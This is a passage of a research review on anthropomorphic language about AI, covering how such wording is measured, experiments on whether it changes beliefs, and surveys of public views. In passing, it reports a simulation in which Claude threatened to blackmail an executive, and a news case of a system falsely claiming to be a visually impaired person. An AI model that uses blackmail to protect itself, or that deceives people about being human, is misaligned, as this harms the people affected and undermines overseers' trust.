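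Cheng and colleagues give the example "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." Suppose the program removes the first four words, and RoBERTa then gives "he" a probability of 0.20, "she" 0.10 and "it" 0.06 (all the probabilities here are invented). The ratio of human to non-human pronouns is 0.30 / 0.06 = 5, and the score is ln 5, or about 1.6. For "Engineers trained the model on a million photographs", suppose the human pronouns total 0.01 and the non-human ones 0.40. The ratio is 0.025 and the score about −3.7. A text containing only these two sentences would score their average, about −1.0.

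Most real sentences resemble the second. In a random sample of 300 from the researchers' collection, the average was −3.28, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 in favour of a non-human pronoun. A rising average therefore means that writers have moved slightly away from treating AI as an object, though they are still far from treating it as a person.

To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that implied emotion, thought or human-like action. The marked sentences were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. But on the random sample, the two readers at first agreed only moderately (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they reached 0.87 only after discussing their differences.

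### Where AnthroScore fails

The score depends on the words around the gap, regardless of what the sentence asserts. Cheng and colleagues' examples of high-scoring sentences include one saying that large language models "don't actually think". One of their low-scoring examples is about DeepMind making AI models that can mimic human cognition, and it probably scores low because the company performs the action in that sentence.

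AnthroScore also often removes the wording it is meant to detect, because it deletes the whole noun phrase that mentions the AI. Deleting "conscious AI systems" also deletes "conscious", and deleting "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities" leaves nothing human-like behind. *AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) tested the program on 600 hand-labelled sentences from research abstracts. The test used F1, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of true cases found. AnthroScore scored between 0.26 and 0.33 on sentences where the human-like element was a verb or adjective. It recognised about a tenth of the phrases that cast AI in a human role, such as "AI coach". A rival program whose model had been further trained on nineteenth-century writing about machines scored between 0.67 and 0.86.

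The test disadvantaged AnthroScore because Lonke and colleagues chose sentences likely to contain human-like language and counted every score between −1 and 1 as a miss. When used as its designers intended, the program wrongly flagged none of the sentences with verbs and adjectives. Its errors are mostly missed cases, which fits Cheng and colleagues' view that their figures are a lower bound.

The method also depends on pronouns that distinguish people from things. Many languages have no equivalent of "it", although Resi's *Measuring Anthropomorphism in Italian Specialized Language on AI* adapts the measure to Italian.

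Newer language models may do better. Hou and colleagues checked their counting program against their own reading of 100 samples. They agreed with 94% of the phrases it flagged, and it found 92% of the phrases they had marked. They instructed it to skip denials such as "AI does not understand language", so it should avoid AnthroScore's most embarrassing error. Those figures measure agreement with one team's definition, and others might define human-like language differently.

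### Counts in research papers and the news

Cheng and colleagues applied AnthroScore to the abstracts of about 602,000 computer science and statistics papers posted between 2007 and 2023, and to 55,000 from computational linguistics, the field that produced much of the technology behind chatbots. Average scores rose over time in both collections. Papers about language models scored higher than others, and within those papers the models scored higher than other technical objects such as algorithms.

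Human-like language rose in computer science as a whole partly because a growing share of papers were about machine learning. Among the ten largest subject areas in the bigger collection, only machine learning showed a significant increase within the field.

*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the abstracts of about 600 papers from a leading computational linguistics conference in 2022, and 49 articles about AI that BBC News, the New York Times and the Register published in May and June 2023. Two students labelled each document, and a senior academic settled disagreements. The labels were plain, explicit ("the model understands") and ambiguous ("the model learnt"). "The model learnt" is ambiguous because an expert would recognise a metaphor, while a newcomer might think the model learns as a pupil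 does.

| | Research abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with ambiguous human-like wording | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Claims with explicit human-like wording | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Documents with any human-like wording | 64% | 88% |
| Documents with explicit human-like wording | 13% | 47% |

The paper's opening summary says 74% of abstracts had some human-like wording, but the counts in the paper come to 64%. The difference between news articles and abstracts is also smaller than the last two rows suggest. An average article contained about 15 claims and an average abstract about six, so articles had more chances to include at least one human-like phrase. The share of claims with such wording was almost equal, at about 25% in news and 23% in abstracts. The main difference was in explicit wording, which was two and a half times as common in the news, though that figure is based on 55 sentences.

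Shardlow and colleagues then trained a model on the labelled abstracts and ran it on nearly 45,000 others, from 1991 to 2023. Human-like wording increased at all eight conferences they followed and in the smaller venues they grouped together. On a scale where 1 means every claim is explicitly human-like, the yearly averages ranged from about 0.02 to 0.15. The model's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.52, compared with 0.19 for AnthroScore, which had not been tuned to those labels. The two methods agree poorly on individual abstracts, but both found an upward trend in computational linguistics, which makes the trend more believable. Both results could still reflect the field's shift towards language models, and both series stop in 2023.

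There is less evidence about the news. Cheng and colleagues compared research abstracts with about 13,700 headlines and opening lines of news stories that cited papers in their collection. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts in each of the ten largest subject areas, but their scores did not rise significantly over time. Headline style may explain some of the gap, since editors like short sentences with a single vivid actor, and the verbs that distinguished high-scoring headlines included "beat", "fool" and "hire".

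Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University reached a more reassuring result in a study of news writing from around the world. To their surprise, writers did not typically describe AI in human terms, News From The States reported. In context, even verbs such as "learns" did not always portray the technology as a person. This is compatible with Shardlow's finding that about three-quarters of the claims in news articles were plain. Nearly nine in ten articles contain some human-like wording, but most sentences contain none.

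### Company wording and the news that follows it

None of these counts covers advertisements or product pages, where marketing would show most directly. Inie and her co-authors included company blog posts, but their list of categories shows only what kinds of wording occur, not how often.

*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues that companies routinely describe their systems in human-like terms, such as "reasoning capabilities" and "hallucinating", and that the media have "largely let them set the terms of the debate". The essay does not measure this. Cheng and colleagues come closest by comparing headlines with the research papers behind them, and their results suggest that journalists add human-like wording that the papers did not have. But coverage of a product launch might copy the company's wording more closely, since the announcement already reads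 like a story.

To test Bender and Inie's claim, researchers could compare each announcement with the articles about it, checking whether the company's phrases reappear and whether reporters put them in quotation marks. They could also check how reporters described the same product before the announcement. If reporters were already writing that chatbots "think", finding the word in later articles would show only that companies and journalists share a vocabulary.

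### The dispute over human-like words

One of critics' two main objections is that human-like words overstate what a system does. Bender and Inie trace this complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer hopes they do. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding.

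The other objection is about responsibility. "ChatGPT helps the students" describes only what the software does and leaves out what the company and the students do. Bender and Inie argue that such sentences hide the decisions of the people who build and use a system, so that nobody has to answer for its harmful output. Deroy (2023) argues that official language has the same problem. *The Ethics of Terminology* examines why institutions keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI" and disputes the usual defences, which appeal to what AI already is or to how people and the law already treat it.

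People who accept some human-like words argue that the words are useful. The American Philosophical Association blog's *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024) says that words such as "know" and "infer" help people write effective prompts, anticipate a chatbot's behaviour and describe its errors, though it also warns of the danger. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more general version of this argument. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that he distinguished explaining a complex system by its physical mechanism, by what it is designed for, and by treating it as an agent with intentions. A person playing against a chess program can predict its next move far more easily by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing its circuits.

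Cheng and colleagues worry about misleading language but admit that researchers are in a "double bind". Language models often perform better when a user writes "Think step by step", so skilled users have to address them as if they could think. Shardlow and colleagues do not want to abolish human-like terms either, and say they use them in their own papers. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London takes a middle position. He warns that chatbots exploit people's readiness to see a fellow human, but the university's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots* presents his proposal as a way to cope with a "strange, new sort of intelligence", a description Bender and Inie would not accept.

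The disagreement is about what a word like "intelligent" refers to. Bender and Inie hold that even performing a task flawlessly does not make a system intelligent, so no test of behaviour could justify the word. McDermott's rule was less strict, because he allowed that a researcher might show that "G0034" implemented part of understanding. Evidence can show that a system "plans" if the word describes a pattern of behaviour, but the same evidence leaves the question open if the word also implies an inner life, as it often does for people.

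### What would decide particular cases

Many disputed words make claims that researchers can check once someone says what they mean:

- **"Plans"** implies that later steps shape earlier ones. Researchers could block a later step and see whether the system changes what it does first.
- **"Remembers"** implies that information survives from one occasion to another. A user could test this by opening a new session.
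- **"Understands"** could mean that a system copes with unfamiliar versions of a problem, and performance on reworded questions would show whether it does.
- **"Lied"** needs more evidence. Shardlow and colleagues quote a news report in which a system "lied" by telling someone that it was a person with a visual impairment. The statement was false. To call it a lie, a reporter would also want evidence that the system had the correct information and that the falsehood served some goal it was pursuing.
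- **"Feels"** and **"cares"** can't be checked in this way, so a company that says its chatbot cares about its users has no evidence it could offer as substantiation.

Writers need to know who did the work before they can say accurately who acted. Bender and Inie's advice to name the human user suits a student who asks ChatGPT for a summary. Naming people would also have been right for the shopping app Nate, if prosecutors are correct that contractors in a call centre made the purchases. But "mathematicians used a model to disprove Erdős's conjecture" would be misleading about the unit-distance problem, because the model produced the central idea and the mathematicians checked it. Writers can exaggerate a machine's part, but a rule that always makes people the actors would understate it in cases like this.

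### From wording to belief

The counts are evidence only for the second link in the chain from claim to policy, that people encounter the language. Even that evidence is partial, because the counts give each abstract or headline the same weight, however many people read it. A conference abstract mostly reaches specialists who know what "learn" means in their field, while a newspaper's front page may reach millions who don't.

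Shardlow and colleagues' "ambiguous" label depends on the reader, since one person can take a sentence as a harmless metaphor while another takes it as a description of a mind. Writers' word choices don't reveal their own beliefs either, since some researchers criticise human-like language while using it. Familiar terms may also no longer make people think of human qualities, much as few people picture a rodent when someone mentions a computer mouse.

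Chen and colleagues point out that earlier studies of common messages about AI did not examine whether those messages change how people think. Hou and colleagues found that wording alone had little immediate effect, whereas Chen and colleagues found that videos presenting chatbots as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to the chatbots.

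## Experiments on whether human-like descriptions change beliefs

Counts of human-like phrases leave open whether the wording changes what people believe. The two most detailed experiments on that question reached different results.

### Human-like and plain versions of the same articles

Hou and colleagues recruited 900 paid online participants in the United States between January and May 2026, none with a background in computing, and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. The articles they had edited were about language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each participant read seven or eight pages, in either the human-like or the plain version. A separate group of 97 read unedited extracts about the dangers of AI from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving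 Google, and Anthropic's report of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. They rated their agreement that humans may lose control of AI. They judged whether AI would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether they would want it to take over those roles. They also said how much they thought safety testing can achieve and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues drew 13 measures from these answers and checked whether each changed more among readers of the human-like version than among readers of the plain one.

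### Bayes factors and the results

A non-significant result from an ordinary test could mean that wording has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 8 in favour of "no effect" means that the results would be eight times as probable if wording made no difference as if it made some. It does not mean that "no effect" is eight times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Hou and colleagues treated values up to 3 as inconclusive, values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong evidence.

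The table gives their results. In the last column, a value below 1 favours the view that the danger text changed nothing.

| Measure | Human-like against plain wording: Bayes factor for *no* effect | Danger text: Bayes factor for a change |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 | 0.7 |
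| AI will match doctors | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| AI will match teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| AI will replace human experts | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| AI can substitute for human company | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| The six questions above on replacing people, combined | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| Safety testing works | 8.0 | 37 |
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 | 147,324 |

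There was moderate evidence that human-like wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, and the result for teachers was inconclusive. The danger text lowered readers' rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points, a tenth of the scale, and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points. The questionnaire detected these changes within one session, so insensitivity does not explain why it found no effect of wording.

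The table probably understates how much the danger text increased fear of losing control. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, and the later ones were more extreme, such as whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI systems off. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points among readers of the ordinary articles but by only 0.14 among readers of the danger text, who ended up more worried than the other readers. The Bayes factor does not reflect this difference because it compares readers of the danger text only with their own earlier answers.

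A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect would typically be about an eighth of the answer scale, or half a point on a scale that runs four points from end to end. Their result on language models and society shows what this does. Readers of both versions became more positive by the same 0.13 points, so the measured difference was about zero. In that case the Bayes factor for no effect is

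√(1 + *τ*² / *s*²),

where *τ* is the typical effect that the rival hypothesis predicts and *s* is the standard error, the uncertainty in the measured difference. With *τ* = 0.5, the published value of 6.64 implies a standard error of about 0.08. The true difference is then probably no more than 0.15 points in either direction, or 4% of the scale. If the rival hypothesis predicts an effect half as large, *τ* is 0.25 and the same data give only 3.43.

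Hou and colleagues ran this check separately for each measure and technology, and describe the results as generally consistent. None of the 26 comparisons produced even moderate evidence of an effect at any setting. The closest was the question of whether AI will match teachers, where answers after the passages on language models gave weak evidence of an effect at every setting, with Bayes factors between 1.2 and 2.1. Moderate evidence of no effect appeared in 17 comparisons under the original assumption but in only five when the assumed effect was half as large, so the experiment is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

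Participants also described a pictured chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that the danger text made these descriptions more human-like, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, inconclusive by their own threshold. They had better evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that human-like wording about language models did not spread into readers' own writing.

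### Chatbots presented as machines, tools or companions

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks that suit them. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

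| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional capacities, including self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| How human-like the models are overall | 2.62 | 2.15 | 0.47 |

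The companion video raised participants' ratings of language models' mental capacities by 6% of the scale overall, and by about 9% for cognitive and emotional capacities. Even after watching it, the average participant came close to denying that language models have any emotional capacities. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not merely repeating what they had heard.

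Viewers of the machine and tool videos gave about the same capacity ratings as people who saw no video, but their other opinions changed. Those who saw the tool video trusted the models' answers more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31), even though the companion video raised belief in a chatbot's mind. This contrasts with a common worry among critics of human-like framing that people who see a mind in a chatbot will trust it too much.

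Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, with no sign that its effect had changed in nine months. However, the average rating for cognitive capacities across all groups fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

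They also tested whether the videos changed behaviour. Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after reading a fictitious chatbot's response to each one. Half of the responses from the chatbot, called Theta, were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. This rate barely differed between the four groups, so the companion video did not make people rely on the chatbot more, even though it had changed their beliefs about its mind.

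The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, a drop of 30 percentage points, compared with 23 points across all participants. Rejecting inconsistent answers did not necessarily lead people to the right answer, because the researchers had made half of them correct.

Using the chatbot also lowered people's ratings of its abilities. Viewers of the companion video who had already worked with Theta rated its cognitive capacities at 5.41, against 5.83 for those who had not. Theta made far more mistakes than participants probably saw in ordinary chatbot use, so using a more reliable chatbot might have left the ratings unchanged or even raised them.

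### Product descriptions and the label "trustworthy"

Two other experiments tested descriptions of products, and both mostly found no effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 products, such as a language-learning app and a drone system, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each in under 80 words. Their 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one with each kind of description, and chose the one they would be more likely to trust. When they answered for themselves as users, they chose the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

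People did favour human-like pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in one round they favoured plain pitches for drones. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would appear by chance. But the preference for human-like pitches for personal assistants recurred in a second round, in which Inie and colleagues used a different kind of human-like wording for the same products.

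The choice between two products was also a crude measure. In the first round, about four in five participants chose the same shopping assistant regardless of how the pitches were worded, which left little room for wording to affect the choice. Many participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. Because participants had to choose one product, the experiment could not detect wording that raised trust in both.

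Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked about driver-assistance systems. The label did not significantly change how much people blamed the AI in three imagined incidents, how confident they would feel using it, or their overall acceptance of it. But people who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more strongly that such systems "care about our well-being". They were also slightly more likely to think that learning to use one would be easy, though that result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the eight such questions tested.

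Dorsch and Deroy point out that their description of trustworthy AI said such AI should care about ethical norms. Participants may therefore have been responding to this statement rather than to the word "trustworthy".

### Why the results differ

The two largest bodies of evidence, from Hou and Chen, differ in at least three ways that might explain their results.

The best-supported explanation for the differing results is that some experiments changed only the wording, while others gave people an explicit message. Hou and colleagues changed verbs and the subjects of sentences but kept the information the same, whereas Chen and colleagues' companion video made a claim about what language models are. Hou's participants did change their minds when they read an explicit argument that AI is dangerous. Inie and colleagues changed only the wording of their pitches and found no overall effect.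 Dorsch and Deroy's clearest result concerned a quality that their text had practically stated. No experiment tested this explanation in isolation, because none gave the same questionnaire both to people who read a reworded passage and to people who received an explicit companion message.

**Text or video.** The danger text changed opinions, and the machine and tool videos did not lead people to attribute more mental capacities to AI, so the medium cannot be the whole explanation. The narrator's voice and animated pictures may still have strengthened the companion message. To check, researchers would have to give some people the same script to read.

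Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, responsibility and loss of control, while Chen and colleagues asked whether language models think or feel. Neither study covered both topics. Someone could come to believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing their view of whether it will replace teachers. Human-like wording might have raised Hou's participants' ratings of mental capacities if the researchers had asked for them. The studies also differ in whether they varied wording or message, so the existing data cannot show which difference explains their differing results.

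Hou and colleagues' sample size is a less likely reason. Chen's companion video moved ratings by 6% to 9% of the scale, and Hou's data on the question about society were precise enough to detect an effect that large. The date is also a poor explanation, though it can't be ruled out. Hou's participants took part more than a year after Chen's first group, when more people had experience with chatbots, but the effect held steady over the nine months between Chen's two experiments.

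One more experiment could separate most of these possibilities. Four groups would each see one version of the material: the companion script as text, the same script as video, Hou's human-like passages, or Hou's plain passages. All four groups would then answer questions about both minds and society.

### Exaggerated claims about ability

The experiments on wording mostly left open whether people overestimate what a product can do, the belief that overclaiming most directly affects. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* by misdescribing real language models. Each of 162 people used one of six OpenAI or Anthropic models after reading a web page that introduced it with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of participants. For another third it described a stronger model than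 the one they would use, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-3.5, and for the rest it described a weaker one.

Before typing anything, participants who had seen the exaggerated page rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had seen the understated page rated it at 4.79, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants who had seen an accurate page rated it at 5.33. Overselling therefore raised the rating by only 0.13 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with groups of 54. Underselling had a larger effect, lowering the rating by 0.54 points, possibly because the accurate descriptions were already impressive and left less room for exaggeration.

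Participants then used their models to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent humorous acronyms. Their ratings moved towards the models' real abilities, but a gap remained after the session. The quality of the results depended on which model people had actually used, not on what they had read on the page. Morabito and colleagues found that people's ratings changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, and had almost no connection with the quality of the finished work. Buyers may therefore be slow to correct a false impression of a tool, even while using it. But the participants had only one session, and people who use a model every day for months have much more chance to learn its limits.

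von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, studied a product that contained no AI at all. Twenty-eight students did the same pointing and clicking task three times with an ordinary computer mouse. Before one round the researchers presented it as a plain mouse. Before another they said that predictive AI would smooth its movements, and before a third that AI would adjust it using readings from a sensor under the student's other hand. The sensor measured nothing, and the team even staged a small technical fault to make the set-up more believable.

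The students expected to do much better with the supposed AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, their expectations averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each AI version. Their measured performance, which combines speed and accuracy, was practically identical in all three rounds, at 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second. They also did not report a lighter workload or better usability on standard questionnaires. But in interviews, some described the predictive version as smoother and faster, and none suspected a trick.

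Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that AI washing changes expectations. The effect was large, but the researchers asked the students to compare each version with the others, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. With 28 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on performance.

A similar experiment tested how drivers respond to the name and description of a driver-assistance system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the American motoring organisation AAA, recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. All of them drove the same vehicle with the same system. Half learned that it was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that stressed its abilities and convenience, while the rest learned that it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that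 stressed its limits. The foundation's director, David Yang, said in AAA's account that "subtle differences in tone and emphasis" significantly influenced people's understanding and expectations of the system.

In *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, drivers received training through a brochure, a video or an in-person demonstration. The researchers started from the idea that a description might shape expectations even if everything in it is accurate. Because the training covered a real system, the experiment supports the worry about Tesla's "Autopilot" better than a survey of reactions to names could. But the name and the training changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name.

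### Chatbots designed to seem human

A company can also make the product more human-like by giving it a name, a warm manner or pauses before its replies. This differs from describing the product in human terms because users encounter the design throughout the conversation.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of human-like chatbot designs on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers separately varied how human-like its presentation was and how sociable it was. The version with the more human-like presentation was called Alex or a local equivalent, wrote informally, used emojis and took varying amounts of time to answer. The more sociable version expressed warmth and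 empathy and asked follow-up questions.

The chatbot with both features scored 0.39 points higher than the plainest one on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like. Each feature alone produced about half that increase. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence, competence and consciousness did not significantly change. They may have had little room to rise, because most people in a preliminary study in ten countries had already given a chatbot high ratings for intelligence and consciousness.

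That preliminary study also suggests what people mean when they call a chatbot human-like. When the 1,100 participants explained their impression in their own words, about a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, more than a fifth mentioned how quickly the chatbot answered, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. People may give a chatbot a high score for "conscious" on a questionnaire without having thought about whether it has an inner life before being asked.

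Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with questions and a game played for real money, and found no general increase. A design that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower it in another. They conclude that universal restrictions on human-like design would not suit such varied reactions. They did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, but the experiment used a competitor's model, and the direction of the results within each country is still informative. The conversations were short and avoided sensitive subjects, so the findings may not apply to people who regularly confide in a companion chatbot.

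A product's interface can also suggest ability without human-like features. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. People who saw three rated it as more versatile, but the display had no other reliable effect, including on how intelligent they thought it was. Participants who considered the assistant versatile also tended to call it intelligent and trustworthy, but they gave these ratings at the same time, so the link may reflect some people's more favourable view of AI in general.

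### Robot videos with and without labels

Staged robot demonstrations in recent years prompted a much larger experiment. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, surveyed 9,341 people in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States in June and July 2025. Each watched 12 short videos, some of robots acting by themselves, some of teleoperated robots, and some computer-generated. Half of the participants also saw text that stated whether the footage was computer-generated or the robot was teleoperated, and explained the visual clues. The control group saw only the videos.

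Without labels, people recognised real footage 75% of the time but computer-generated footage only 37%. They correctly identified teleoperation in 65% of the videos that included it. When no operator was involved, they answered correctly only 45% of the time, so many wrongly suspected that someone was controlling the robot or did not rule it out. Hidden operators can therefore also harm honest companies, by making viewers doubt robots that do work alone.

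The control group also misjudged what the robots could do. They were right 46% of the time about whether a robot could perform its task only in a laboratory or in real-world conditions. They were right 28% of the time about which tasks it could manage, when the tasks ranged from an easy one to one beyond its abilities. Nakajima reports that people overestimated the robots without labels, and that labels significantly improved both kinds of judgement.

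Although the labels stated the answer, they raised correct judgements about computer-generated footage by only 4.7 percentage points and about teleoperation by only 2.9 points, averaged over all the videos. Many participants presumably didn't read the labels or didn't believe them. At the end, everyone watched three videos without labels, and people who had seen labels earlier were still about three points better at spotting computer-generated or teleoperated ones. If companies labelled only some of their videos, viewers might become slightly better at judging the rest.

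Nakajima works for the Robotics & AI Institute, which made the real videos, so the researchers knew how each robot was controlled. But these were research videos, not product launches with a famous presenter, and being asked repeatedly whether footage is genuine makes people more suspicious than they would be on social media. The experiment shows that leaving out information about how a robot is controlled impairs viewers' judgement, but it can't show how many people Tesla's Optimus party misled.

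### An experiment on a real advertisement

None of these experiments used a company's own staged film, such as Google's Gemini video, or a false accuracy figure like Workado's 98%. Nor did any of them follow the same people for weeks to see whether a changed belief lasted. An experiment on a real advertisement could randomly divide people into four groups:

1. One group watches the film as the company released it.
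2. Another watches it with the missing information restored on screen, such as the typed prompts, the number of attempts or the presence of an operator.
3. Another watches the released film and reads a news correction the next day.
4. A control group watches an unrelated film of the same length.

The control group is necessary because even an honest film may change beliefs. Comparing the released film with the labelled one would measure the effect of the staging, and comparing the labelled film with the unrelated one would measure the effect of the product itself. Participants would estimate what the system can do and how often it succeeds, and say whether they would buy it or support a law about it. The researchers would test the same system themselves so that they could measure how well calibrated the estimates were, as well as how enthusiastic participants were. They would ask everyone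 the same questions again a month later.

The researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or about 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points when about half of people give a particular answer. That is fewer people than Nakajima surveyed. The researchers could test an accuracy claim in the same way. They could tell one group that a detector of AI-written text is "98% accurate", tell another that it scored 98% on academic writing and 74.5% on a mixture of other texts, and give the control group no figure.

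## What surveys show the public and policymakers believe

Unlike an experiment, a survey records what people already think, whatever the reason, and a good one describes the views of a whole country. Most recent surveys about AI are American, and far more of their questions are about how people feel about the technology than about what they think it can do.

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has tracked concern about AI since 2021, when 37% of US adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that the figure was 50% in June 2025. A year later it was 52% of 3,488 adults, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). These figures don't show whether the public overrates AI, because one person may worry that AI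 works well enough to take their job and another that it gives bad medical advice.

### What people think AI can do

In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. The strongest publicly available models of 2026 came from three American companies, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. On that measure, only the 12% who chose the United States were right, although some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories.

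If advertising shaped this belief directly, the answers should have leaned the other way. Americans presumably see much more promotion of American AI than of Chinese AI, since the chatbots they use most are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. Warnings about losing a technological race may have mattered more than product advertising, but Pew's figures can't show whether they did.

Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 American AI experts, whom Pew found through AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was no more optimistic in February 2026, when Pew asked 5,119 adults about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues,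 2026) reports that 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one.

The gap between experts and the public doesn't show that the public is wrong. The experts know more about the technology, but many of them also earn their living from it, and nobody can yet check a prediction about 2044. How often Americans interact with AI is closer to a matter of fact. In the 2024 surveys, 79% of the experts thought that Americans do so at least several times a day, while 27% of the public said that they did. By February 2026 the public's figure was 36%, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Both groups were estimating, but software that filters spam or picks the next video is easy to use without noticing. People who don't recognise the AI in software that works this way will tend to judge AI by the products that advertise it.

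Surveys about AI's future abilities seem to conflict. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs a survey called *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience* (AIMS). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the American public expects human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence to emerge within two to five years. Yet when forecasting researchers ask the public to predict numbers, such as the score an AI will reach on a named test, people have mostly guessed too low.

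The two kinds of question may measure different things. The AIMS item on sentient AI begins "If you had to guess", and respondents decide for themselves what would count as sentience. Someone can believe that superintelligence is nearly here, perhaps because they keep hearing so, without knowing how well a model does at mathematics. Researchers can also check a forecast of a test score against the actual score, while people could argue for years about whether superintelligence had arrived.

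### Forecasts that expected too little

Forecasts are the best available evidence on whether people overrate or underrate AI progress, because we can eventually check them against what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about advanced AI, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Todd concluded that the general public and *superforecasters*, people who have been very good at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

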